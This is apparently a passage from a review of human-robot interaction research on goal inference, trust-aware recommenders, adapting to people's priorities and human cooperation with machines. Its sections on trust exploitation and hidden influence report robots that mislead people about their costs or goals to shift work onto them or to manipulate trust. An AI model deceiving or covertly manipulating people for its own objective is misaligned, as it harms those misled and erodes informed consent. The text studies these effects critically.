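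The robot generates 50 candidate solutions from random starting strategies, predicts everyone's next position under each, and gives more weight to the candidates that match what the others do. This is the same kind of Bayesian update as in the spill, applied to equilibria instead of goals. Over 100 simulated runs with three players, the method reduced all three players' costs compared with a robot that chose an equilibrium at random. The test favoured the method because the simulated people moved according to the same kind of game solution that the robot used to predict them. Peters and colleagues also assumed that the people had already agreed among themselves. With five players, each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a robot in a moving crowd.

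Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, tried a similar idea on people. A person controlled one of two simulated robot arms, and each arm had to pick up and deliver an object in the same space. The autonomous arm combined a social norm with an estimate of its partner's personality. The norm favours letting whoever has the shortest clear path go first, and the estimate tracks whose interests the partner's choices of equilibrium favour. The simulation halts the arms when needed to prevent a collision. With simulated partners, the method caused fewer than half as many of these safety stops as the best alternative of similar speed.

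Six people then controlled the other arm with a gamepad, and the result reversed. The adaptive robot caused more safety stops than either a "selfish" robot that put itself first or a "waiting" robot that usually waited. (The waiting robot took 36% longer than the selfish one to finish the whole task.) Over repeated trials, stops became rarer with the selfish and waiting robots but not with the adaptive one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learn to keep clear of a robot whose behaviour is fixed, and that the robot's faster movements may also have contributed. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the pilot suggests that people may find it harder to adjust to a robot that keeps adjusting to them, a problem that simulations with fixed partners can't reveal.

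### Falling back on caution

A robot that relies on a model of a person is in danger when the model is wrong. In a self-driving car, a safety monitor is a program that lets the planner drive until a collision becomes hard to avoid, and then takes control. Traditional monitors guard against anything another driver could physically do, so they intervene often and the car makes little progress. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that guards only against plausible manoeuvres as long as the other driver behaves as the model predicts.

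The robot car keeps beliefs about whether the driver is leading or following and how well the driver fits the model. A number called β represents this fit. When β is high, the driver almost always takes the action with the highest reward. As β approaches 0, every manoeuvre becomes equally likely. The monitor ignores manoeuvres with a probability of 0.001 or less under the current beliefs. If a driver keeps doing unexpected things, the belief shifts towards low values of β, so the monitor ignores fewer manoeuvres and returns to guarding against all of them.

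Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated traffic, with 20 encounters per condition. At a roundabout, with drivers who fitted the model, the safety controller took over about 80% less often than under full caution, and the robot's reward rose by about 28%. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the controller took over almost as often as under full caution. There were no collisions with either kind of driver. When the researchers removed the tracking of β, so that the robot always relied on its model, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. They also tested a model that tracked confidence but assumed that drivers don't react to the robot. With this model, the robot avoided collisions, but the safety controller took over about as often as under full caution because drivers who did react deviated from the model's predictions.

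In replays of 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, the drivers broke the new monitor's limits less often than the traditional ones, but they still broke them. People seem to accept smaller margins from each other than even this monitor would allow a robot.

### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

A robot that only watches may wait a long time for useful evidence. For example, someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that brings about situations in which people with different goals would act differently, called "critical decision points". To find them, the robot measures how much the predicted actions differ for each pair of possible goals and adds up the differences. A state is a critical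 decision point if the total exceeds a threshold. The corridor in the spill example was only moderately revealing, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 under the two goals. At a fork where the likelihoods were 0.95 and 0.05, one observation would raise the robot's belief in the more likely goal from 0.5 to 0.95.

Dragan describes an earlier version of this idea, in which an autonomous car edges towards another lane to learn whether the driver there is distracted. An attentive driver will brake. Ghose and colleagues apply the idea to longer tasks. Their robot looks several moves ahead, alternating its own options with the person's likely replies. It scores each possible future by how well it serves the task and how much the person's next move would reveal about them. Then it takes the first action in the best one, observes the person's reply and plans again.

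In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot favours actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching water or a spoon. These actions do little harm if its guess is wrong. They also leave fewer general-purpose steps, so the person soon has to do something specific, such as putting kale in the pan for a stew or in the bowl for a salad.

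Ghose and colleagues compared the method with three others. Bayesian delegation updates its beliefs and helps with the most likely recipe but does not steer the person. Information-gain planning chooses the actions that should change its beliefs the most. The third method looks for decision points but does not account for what has already happened. Without wrong moves, a simulated recipe took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many extra steps each method added.

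| Method | Simulation, average | Smoothie, physical robot | Parfait, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the new method usually made its first correct guess within the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the midpoint, both earlier than the alternatives. The information-gain robot tended to become sure too soon, and fetched an onion for the smoothie. The trials with a physical robot arm consisted of only two demonstrations, with a researcher playing the cook.

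The other task was hide-and-seek, in which a hider follows a secret route, runs if it sees the seeker, and returns to its route once it feels safe. The seeker shows itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, moves out of sight, and watches which way the hider goes. This strategy beat random searching and direct pursuit in all four simulated environments. In the simulations, a robot using direct pursuit was often in the hider's view, so the hider kept dodging and its route stayed hidden. With physical wheeled robots, one autonomous and one controlled by a researcher, the seeker needed an average of 27 steps over 30 trials. Random searching took 39 more steps and direct pursuit 24 more.

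Neither task is mixed-motive, since the cooks share a goal and the players of hide-and-seek have opposite ones. Ghose and colleagues think the method could extend to partly cooperative tasks, but they didn't test one. In such a task, the robot could use what it learns for or against the person. If a cleaning robot learns early that the cook is planning an elaborate dinner, it can stay out of the way or occupy the floor before the cook needs it. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals and of plausible ways to pursue each, and it assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), by some of the same researchers, deals with changing goals.

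### Taking advantage of trust

The robot's goal can also be hidden, in which case the person can infer it from the robot's actions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) compares four strategies for a robot that knows both goals when the person knows only their own.

Losey and Sadigh use the example of a robot and a person setting a table in two steps. At each step, either the robot or the person, but not both, can carry up to two plates. Each gets 1 for every plate on the table at the end, no matter who brought it. Each also takes an effort penalty at each step, equal to a personal weight times the square of the number of plates they carry. The weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. Carrying a second plate adds 1 to the reward and three times the weight to the penalty, so anyone whose weight is below 1/3 would rather carry two plates than one.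 Both would therefore do all the carrying if they had to, but each would prefer the other to do it. When both weights are known to be low, Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot carries.

A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its weight, so it carries every plate. An optimistic robot assumes it can make the person believe anything, so it plans to carry none. A third robot models the person as fully rational, and therefore aware that it may be trying to influence them. The last robot models the person as trusting, meaning they learn from its actions but assume it isn't trying to influence them. The table gives the results for a person who starts out fairly sure that the robot's weight is low.

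| Robot's strategy | Plates robot carries | Plates person carries | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic (as planned) | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Models person as rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Models person as trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate. She infers that carrying is hard for it, because a robot with a low weight would have brought two, and she carries the next two plates herself. A rational person who was fairly sure of the robot's weight would not be fooled. But if she started with almost no idea of the weight, even a rational person would carry two plates. The trick leaves the robot 0.4 better off and the trusting person 2 worse off, and three plates reach the table instead of four.

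Influence can also help both sides. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a target position. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. Both then had lower costs than with a conservative or optimistic robot. One likely reason is that the simulated person initially put the robot's effort weight at around 0.1, when it was about 5, and so expected help that the robot's objective discouraged. The pull moved her estimate in the right direction. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort and the other strategies could do better.

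In the user study, ten volunteers each used a keyboard to help a virtual robot keep a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The robot always helped in five trials, but in the other five it began by unbalancing the pendulum, because its objective also rewarded it for getting the person involved. People worked significantly more with the unbalancing robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time.

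Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright. The volunteers rated the statement that the robot wanted this at an average of 5.6 out of 7 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the unbalancing one. The unbalancing robot had misled them about its goal without their noticing, since they were about equally confident that they understood the two robots.

A robot can use similar reasoning to make its goal clearer. In work that Dragan describes, a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles exaggerated its movement to the side, and people worked out sooner which bottle it was reaching for. The designers had made clarity part of the robot's objective. In the table-pushing simulation, Losey and Sadigh did not reward the robot for misleading anyone, but the misleading pull still emerged because it served the robot's objective.

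### The ethics of hidden influence

A robot that shares space with people will influence them whether or not its designers intend it to, and some of that influence is useful. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects to put down somewhere else. People tend to take an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they have to twist their arm later. The robot held the object so that the comfortable grip also worked for putting it down. This helped the person, and the robot had no separate goal of its own.

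A robot can even help a person by withholding information. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) examined teams in which the person and the robot had the same objective but the person was uncertain about the robot's internal state. In short interactions, people earned more with robots that withheld information than with transparent ones, and rated the two about equally. A robot that explains itself through its movements has to use some of its moves to do so. The accompanying analysis suggests that withholding information helps when there is little time or when people are slow to learn from what the robot does.

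These results support having the robot influence the person when they share a goal. The evidence that influence improves joint results is weaker when their goals differ. It comes mainly from the table-pushing simulation, and the volunteers with the pendulum worked harder for a worse result. A designer who expects the person to benefit should therefore measure the person's payoff separately, since a rise in the robot's reward may only mean that the robot has shifted work onto the person.

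The main objection is that people can't agree to or resist what they don't know about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) connects this to informed consent, because a robot that hides its dangers withholds what people need to know to decide whether to deal with it. A driver can see a car edging into the lane and refuse to make room, but the person who carries two extra plates can't refuse, because she doesn't know that the robot could have carried them.

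*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and defines deception separately, as an attempt to make someone form a false belief. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues is somewhat covert, since a cook may not realise why it keeps fetching spoons, but it serves the cook's own goal and doesn't try to give the cook a false belief. The robot with the plates does try to give the person a false belief, and benefits from it. Whether a robot tries to mislead someone for its own benefit seems to matter more than whether that person could explain its every move.

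Rehabilitation is the hardest case. Losey and Sadigh argue that a robot that gets people to do more could prevent patients from relying on it too much. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) also holds that manipulation isn't inherently unethical, but gives the opposite example of a therapy robot that may keep patients engaged by sticking to what they find comfortable and avoiding the harder work they need. A patient could find either robot pleasant or annoying and still not know which one was helping. One answer is to ask patients at the outset to accept a robot that will sometimes hold back, so that they consent to the method without knowing when the robot is using it. It is unclear whether the method would still work, because the volunteers in the pendulum study weren't warned.

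Experience gives people some protection against a robot's influence. A dinner guest who sees the robot carry two plates for someone else will be harder to fool next time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports that existing methods of influencing people lose their effect as people adapt. For example, after an autonomous car has cut in several times, a driver may speed up to block it. To counter this adaptation, the framework's robot plans for how each action will change the person's future strategy as well as their next move. In studies with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car, the robot maintained its influence better than earlier methods did over more than 25 interactions.

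The researchers present this as a way to regulate influence, and warn that cars which repeatedly cut in could make human drivers more aggressive. But they define influence as a change in the person's behaviour that raises the robot's reward, regardless of the person's reward. Unless designers add the person's reward to the robot's objective, a robot that is good at keeping its influence could keep leaving people with the plates long after they would otherwise have caught on.

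## How a robot adapts to a person's priorities

A robot that has worked out what a person wants can use that knowledge against them, as the robot with the plates did, or adopt their goal as its own. Adopting it is easiest in the mildest kind of conflict, where both members want the whole job done but weigh its parts differently. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Shreyas Bhat of the University of Michigan and colleagues, tests this approach in the town search, where a soldier and a robot may disagree about how much speed and safety matter.

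The participant plays a soldier in a video game and searches 40 sites in turn. At each site, a drone reports the probability that an armed attacker is inside. Sending in an armoured robot first takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who goes straight in loses 5 points of health if there is an attacker. The soldier gets a recommendation, decides what to do, finds out whether there was a threat, and rates their trust in the recommender on a slider. Bhat and colleagues call the recommender a robot, but it is software that gives advice on a screen, so their results are evidence about agents.

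### When priorities lead to different choices

Suppose that an injury counts as a loss of 10 and the delay as a loss of 5. Each member puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on safety and the remaining 1 − w on time. Sending the armoured robot always costs 5(1 − w). Going straight in costs 10w if there is a threat, or 10wp on average if the probability of a threat is p. Protection therefore pays when

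p > 5(1 − w)/(10w).

A recommender with a safety weight of 0.7 favours sending the armoured robot when the probability of a threat is above about 0.21, while a soldier with a safety weight of 0.4 favours it only above 0.75. Both would choose to go straight in at a probability of 0.1 and to send the robot at 0.9, but they disagree at 0.5. At that probability, the recommender's weights give an average loss of 1.5 for sending the robot and 3.5 for going straight in, while the soldier's weights give 3 and 2.

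### A recommender that keeps track of trust

The soldier may ignore the recommender's advice, so the recommender plans with a trust-aware Markov decision process, a one-player version of the Markov game that includes the soldier's trust in the state. The model has to predict how trust changes and how trust affects what the soldier does.

The model represents trust with two numbers, α and β, which work roughly like counts of good and bad experiences. The average level of trust is α/(α + β). After each site, the model adds to α if the recommended action turned out at least as well for the soldier as the alternative, judged by the soldier's own weights. Otherwise it adds to β. To take invented values, if α starts at 6 and β at 4, trust starts at 0.6. If a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β, trust rises to about 0.64 after good advice and falls to 0.5 after bad advice. The amounts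 added vary from person to person. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) sorted participants in an earlier experiment with a similar model into three types, called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

The model bases trust on the outcome of advice, so sensible advice can lower trust. At a threat probability of 0.3, a soldier with a safety weight of 0.7 does best to send the armoured robot every time. But seven times out of ten there is no attacker, and the delay looks like a waste. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which trust was generally low when the person and the recommender were both extremely cautious, even though they had the same priorities.

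In the model, the soldier follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise she chooses for herself, usually the action that is better by her own weights. The recommender chooses its advice by adding the expected immediate reward to the expected later reward, when the soldier may trust it more or less.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a physical robot arm used a related method to clear a table. It moved the plastic bottles first and left the glass, which people were most nervous about, until they had seen it succeed with the bottles. In an experiment with 20 participants, those who worked with this robot stepped in less often, and their teams scored higher, than those whose robot began with the glass.

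Planning around trust can also go wrong. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot that assumed distrustful people would do the opposite of what it recommended. Its best plan was to manipulate their trust, so the researchers had to add a reward for gaining it. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, write that their own model of the soldier avoids the problem without such a reward, as long as the person and the robot have the same values. A trust-aware robot whose priorities differ from the person's could therefore still be manipulative.

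### Learning priorities from choices

The recommender learns how the soldier weighs her priorities from her responses to its advice. It uses the same Bayesian updating as a robot that infers where someone is heading. Roboticists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from choices to the rewards that would explain them.

Suppose the recommender assigns equal probability to the soldier's weight being 0.4 or 0.7, and estimates her trust at 0.6. It uses the average weight, 0.55, as its estimate. At that weight, protection is worthwhile when the threat probability is above about 0.41, so the recommender advises it when the probability is 0.5. Assume that when the soldier decides for herself, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action worth one unit more than the alternative. She would then accept the advice with a probability of about 0.95 if her weight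 is 0.7, and 0.71 if it is 0.4.

If she refuses, the probability that her weight is 0.4 rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. If she accepts, the probability that it is 0.7 rises only to about 0.57, because she may have accepted out of trust. A refusal is therefore much more informative than an acceptance. It lowers the estimated weight to about 0.44, which raises the threshold for protection to 0.63. If the recommender adopts this weight, it will advise her to go straight in the next time the threat probability is 0.5.

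### What adapting achieved

Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies. A *non-learner* assumes the soldier shares its weights. A *non-adaptive learner* estimates the soldier's weights and uses them to predict her trust and choices, but pursues its own objective. An *adaptive learner* also adopts these weights as its own. Every participant completed one mission with each strategy, in varying order.

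In the first study, with 12 engineering students, participants trusted the adaptive learner most and followed its advice most often. The larger study had two experiments. In one, with 30 students, the recommender started with an estimate of people's weights calculated from earlier players of a similar game. In the other, with 24 students, it started by treating all weights as equally likely. The performance score combines the health and time remaining at the end, using the weights each participant had stated beforehand.

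| Starting estimate | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Informed | Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed | Advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
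| Uninformed | Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Uninformed | Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the recommender started with no information about the soldier's priorities, adapting to them significantly raised trust and agreement, and workload was lowest with the adaptive learner. The non-adaptive learner estimated the same priority weights as the adaptive one but did not act on them, and it did hardly better than the non-learner.

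The differences in performance could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, announced that team performance improved, but only participants' impression of their own performance clearly improved. Bhat and colleagues think participants could already make good decisions from the threat probability and search times on the screen, and so behaved much the same with every recommender. If so, agreement rose because the advice moved towards what people would have done anyway. This made the task less frustrating, but it also means the recommender added little to their judgement.

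When the robot had an informed start, adapting had no measurable benefit. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner less predictable. The same problem may have appeared in the pilot study with two robot arms, where people had more trouble staying clear of the arm that kept adapting to them.

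The starting estimate probably affected the fixed recommenders' objectives too. In the 12-person study, which also had an uninformed start, the researchers set the objective of both non-adapting recommenders using the same even spread of weights, which averages 0.5. In their simulations, where injury and delay both count as 10, a recommender with a weight of 0.5 never has a reason to advise protection, because protection would only break even if an attack were certain. Most people in this task care more about health than time. If the 24-person experiment used the same settings, its fixed recommenders gave advice that many participants would have found reckless. In the informed experiment, the recommenders' weights were already close to most participants' own. Adapting therefore had a clear advantage only over a badly chosen fixed objective.

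People's priorities vary more outside a university, so a well-chosen objective may be harder to find there. In the simulations, mismatched priorities reduced trust in the recommender only slightly when threats were rare, but much more when they were common.

### Newer ways to learn priorities

The recommender in these experiments assumes that a person's weights stay the same, but a soldier with two minutes left may accept risks that she refused at the start. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used an online study to learn how people's weights vary with the state of the mission. In simulation, a robot with varying weights achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights. The researchers chose risk levels that would bring out a difference between the two, so the size of the benefit in an ordinary mission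 is unclear.

A robot can also ask people to compare examples of its behaviour. *CRED* (2026) learns weights from such comparisons and uses them on physical robots that moved objects over a table and travelled across different surfaces. In the user study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads. The researchers could therefore check the learned weights against the right answer, but the study can't show how people react when a robot adapts to their own priorities.

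Learning a separate set of weights for each person may be impractical, because people give little feedback and it is unreliable. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead groups people with similar preferences and trains a limited set of robot behaviours for them, partly because of regulatory constraints on what developers can deploy. A person with unusual priorities would get whichever available behaviour fits them most closely.

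People can also teach a robot deliberately. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with only simulated people, who estimated what the robot believed about their preferences and chose actions to correct those beliefs. When they chose too randomly, the robot never settled on an answer. But the most rational ones were worse teachers than slightly less rational ones, apparently because always taking the best action reveals less about the alternatives.

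People can care about how a robot learns their priorities as well as how accurately it does so. According to the literature review in *Improving through Interaction* (2026), adapting to preferences has made assembly work more efficient, but people also value control over how a robot helps them and may feel that a fully autonomous assistant takes that control away. When a recommender adjusts its weights without telling people, it gives them what they seem to want but doesn't let them confirm it.

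### When a robot should not adopt a person's priorities

Adapting to someone can raise their trust without helping the mission. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust. The people were simulated, so this result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows why a designer can't use trust as a stand-in for performance. Bhat and colleagues note that a person's priorities may not be the best ones for the task. They suggest a middle ground between full alignment and none, especially with extremely cautious people.

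A person's choices may also misrepresent their priorities. Stanford AI Lab describes experiments in which people facing uncertain outcomes tended to choose the safer option even when it was worse on average. With the illustrative costs above, a soldier who sends the armoured robot at a threat probability of 0.15 appears to have a safety weight of at least 0.77. Her actual weight may be lower, and she may be overreacting to a small risk. If so, a recommender that copies her choices would repeat her overreaction.

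One remedy is to model attitudes to risk separately. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) found in simulation that an agent coordinated better when it inferred its partner's attitude to risk than when it assumed the partner was rational. In a study described in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), however, robots that mistook risk-averse people for risk-seekers, or the reverse, earned less reward and completed fewer tasks with both simulated and real partners.

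The more basic difficulty is that the robot's objective may reflect the priorities of someone other than the person it adapts to. Suppose a commander set the recommender's safety weight at 0.7 because an injured soldier cannot search the next town. In the worked example, the recommender switched after a single refusal to advising the soldier to go straight in. Its advice would now match the soldier's preference, but the commander would still want the armoured robot used. The disagreement between soldier and commander would remain, and the recommender would no longer act on the commander's priorities.

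The same question arises in physical rehabilitation, which Bhat and colleagues suggest as an application. Some patients accept more pain to recover faster, and others prefer a slower, gentler programme. If only the patient's comfort and recovery are at stake, there is a good case for the robot adopting the patient's priorities. But the clinic may need to free the place for someone else, or the therapist may think the patient will regret the gentler programme, and the robot can't learn about these concerns from the patient's choices.

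### Adapting within fixed limits

A designer can partly answer this objection by fixing what must not change and letting the robot adapt everything else. Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, built a feeding robot this way. The programmers write constraints that every plan must satisfy, such as avoiding collisions and staying within reach. Many plans usually satisfy them all, and the robot learns which of these a person prefers. It might learn which sauce they like with which food, or how much they mind its arm blocking their view. Even when it experiments, it tries only plans that meet the fixed constraints.

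The method learned preferences better and faster than four alternatives in three simulated environments, and 60 people in an online study significantly preferred its choices to those of a robot that did not personalise. A demonstration with a physical robot covered five meals, four of them simulated. In the fifth, the robot moved the plate so its arm would not block the user's view. These results are encouraging for preferences that are compatible with the robot's constraints. If no plan satisfies both, the robot falls back on a default behaviour and the person's preferences are not met.

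Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, present a method that learns a person's preferences with a mathematical guarantee that the robot will never rank a behaviour that breaks a written safety rule above one that keeps it. Each behaviour gets a positive score if it keeps the rule and a negative score if it breaks it. The person's preferences set weights that multiply parts of the score. All the weights are positive, so they can make a score larger or smaller but can't change its sign. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from people, a route that keeps 3 metres away scores +1 and one that keeps 1.5 metres away scores −0.5, so the robot will rank the first route higher however much someone prefers the second.

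The guarantee covers only dangers that someone has written into the rule, but evidence suggests that robots need something like it. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tested an earlier form of the method on simulated cars approaching a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Ordinary preference learning usually led to unsafe choices, but the version with fixed rules did not.

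A softer limit caps how much a person's preferences can count. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks for training robots, rewards a robot for touching a person with the force and speed they like. The reward for meeting preferences makes up between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward at each step. Unlike a strict rule, this cap lets the robot give up some progress on the task to please the person.

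In the town search, the commander could require the recommender to advise protection whenever the threat probability is above 0.6, and let it follow the soldier's priorities below that. A recommender with a fixed safety weight of 0.7 disagrees with a soldier whose weight is 0.4 at every site where the threat probability is between 0.21 and 0.75. Under the commander's rule, an adaptive recommender that has learned her weight disagrees with her only between 0.6 and 0.75. These remaining disagreements are at dangerous sites, where the commander cares most about the outcome.

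For those sites, the robot can still adapt how it acts on a disagreement. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, people steered an on-screen robot across a frozen lake full of holes, and the robot could block a move or replace it with its own. Among 29 people, teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked that robot least and preferred one that interrupted and explained why. A second study, with 25 people, tested a robot that estimated how likely each person was to comply and used that estimate to choose when and how to intervene. It outscored a robot with fixed rules for intervening, and 68% of participants liked it best. But the robot and the players had the same goal. A soldier who understands the recommender's reasons and still cares more about time may be harder to persuade.

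## Whether people cooperate with machines as they do with people

A robot that adapts to a person's priorities gives up part of its own objective, and in a mixed-motive team its designers may hope that the person will reciprocate. People often reciprocate less with a machine than with another person. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. It does not appear in every experiment, and the exceptions give some idea of what causes it.

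### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine either because they expect it to defect or because they expect it to cooperate and decide to take advantage. To find out which, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation*. Each participant played one game, once, for real money. Participants never saw their partner and only read that it was another person or an artificial intelligence, usually with a short description. The AI was a software agent that cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

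In the Trust game, which 403 people played, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was worth 2 cents. Given that choice, 75% of second players shared with a person and 34% shared with the agent, so the odds of sharing were about a sixth as high with the agent.

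A second player with social weight w values sharing at 70 + 70w and taking everything at 100, so she should share if w is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If people chose this way, more than twice as many gave at least that much weight to a person as to the agent.

Distrust can't explain the difference, because the second player already knows that her partner has cooperated. Most second players had also expected this cooperation (83% from the agent and 79% from a person), so it wasn't a surprise. First players, who have to trust their partner but have no chance to exploit anyone, passed the decision to the agent about as often as to a person (78% and 74%).

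Karpus and colleagues also tested three games in which both players choose at the same time, with just over 200 people in each. The first figure in each pair in the table is for a human partner and the second is for the agent.

| Game | Cooperated | Expected partner to cooperate | Cooperated, among those who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% / 34% | 79% / 83% | 80% / 35% |
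| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 59% / 52% | 71% / 54% |
| Chicken | 69% / 56% | 67% / 70% | 73% / 57% |
| Stag hunt | 86% / 80% | 78% / 79% | 98% / 91% |

The stag hunt tested whether people just want to beat machines. A player who defected on a cooperative partner got 50 points instead of 100, but the partner got nothing. Few people gave up those 50 points to come out ahead of the machine. People cooperated clearly less with machines than with humans only in the games where defecting on a cooperative partner earned more money.

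In the last experiment, 326 people played a game with up to three decisions. The first player can stop or continue, and if she continues, the second player has the same choice. The second player can't earn more by continuing than by stopping, so continuing is a pure favour. If both continue, the first player chooses between $1 each and $2 for herself. The total is the same either way, so the only reasons to share are fairness and returning the favour. Of the first players who reached this decision, 43% shared with a person and 22% with the agent. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was the agent.

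The evidence is much stronger for some of these games than others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was significant only because the researchers tested for a drop rather than a change in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.33 to 1.01, includes 1, which would mean no penalty. When the researchers repeated the Trust game and chicken with new descriptions of the agent, exploitation persisted in the Trust game but seemed weaker in chicken. The penalty is therefore best established where people know that the machine has already cooperated and that they can profit from its cooperation.

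### Why people may feel they owe a machine less

The simplest explanation is that taking points from a program harms nobody. A program can't spend money, and Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting one may often be rational. They also suggest that people cooperate with each other partly to return a sacrifice, since a human partner who cooperates has resisted a temptation. People may think that a machine has only done what its designers built it to do, and so has made no sacrifice to return.

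Participants cooperated less with the agent than with a person, even though they expected as much cooperation from it. This seems different from ordinary prejudice against outsiders, since people cooperate less with members of other social groups mainly because they expect less cooperation from them. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. A robot can therefore earn a reputation for reliability and still receive little cooperation in return.

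Real robots usually work for someone, so exploiting them harms someone. If the warehouse worker leaves all the restocking to the contractor's robot, the contractor loses orders. In the repeated experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the agent earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it in the Trust game. A named person might get more consideration than an institution. In research the group cites in its later work, people shared more with a computer when they knew that its earnings determined another person's pay. An operator could use this by making clear who loses when people exploit a robot.

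### The United States and Japan

The participants in the first four experiments were in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared the US participants' choices in the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with those of 600 people in Japan. The Japanese participants read a translation of the same instructions and, like the US participants, played once with a partner they knew only by a label.

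In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a person and 56% with the agent. This gap of 10 percentage points could be due to chance, and it was much smaller than the 41-point gap among Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese cooperated about equally often with people (41%) and with the agent (42%).

These results don't prove that Japan has no machine penalty. Karpus and colleagues calculated that if the true penalty in Japan were as large as the one they observed there, their study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. They had better evidence, mainly from the Trust game, that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, so the pandemic could have affected how people played. But it probably doesn't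 explain the Trust game result, because the earlier team had repeated that game during the pandemic and still found exploitation.

Japanese participants who exploited the agent also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Americans who exploited a person averaged 1.5. The true difference between Americans' guilt about exploiting a person and about exploiting the agent may be larger. Only a quarter of American second players took everything from a person, compared with two thirds from the agent, and that quarter were probably the ones least prone to guilt.

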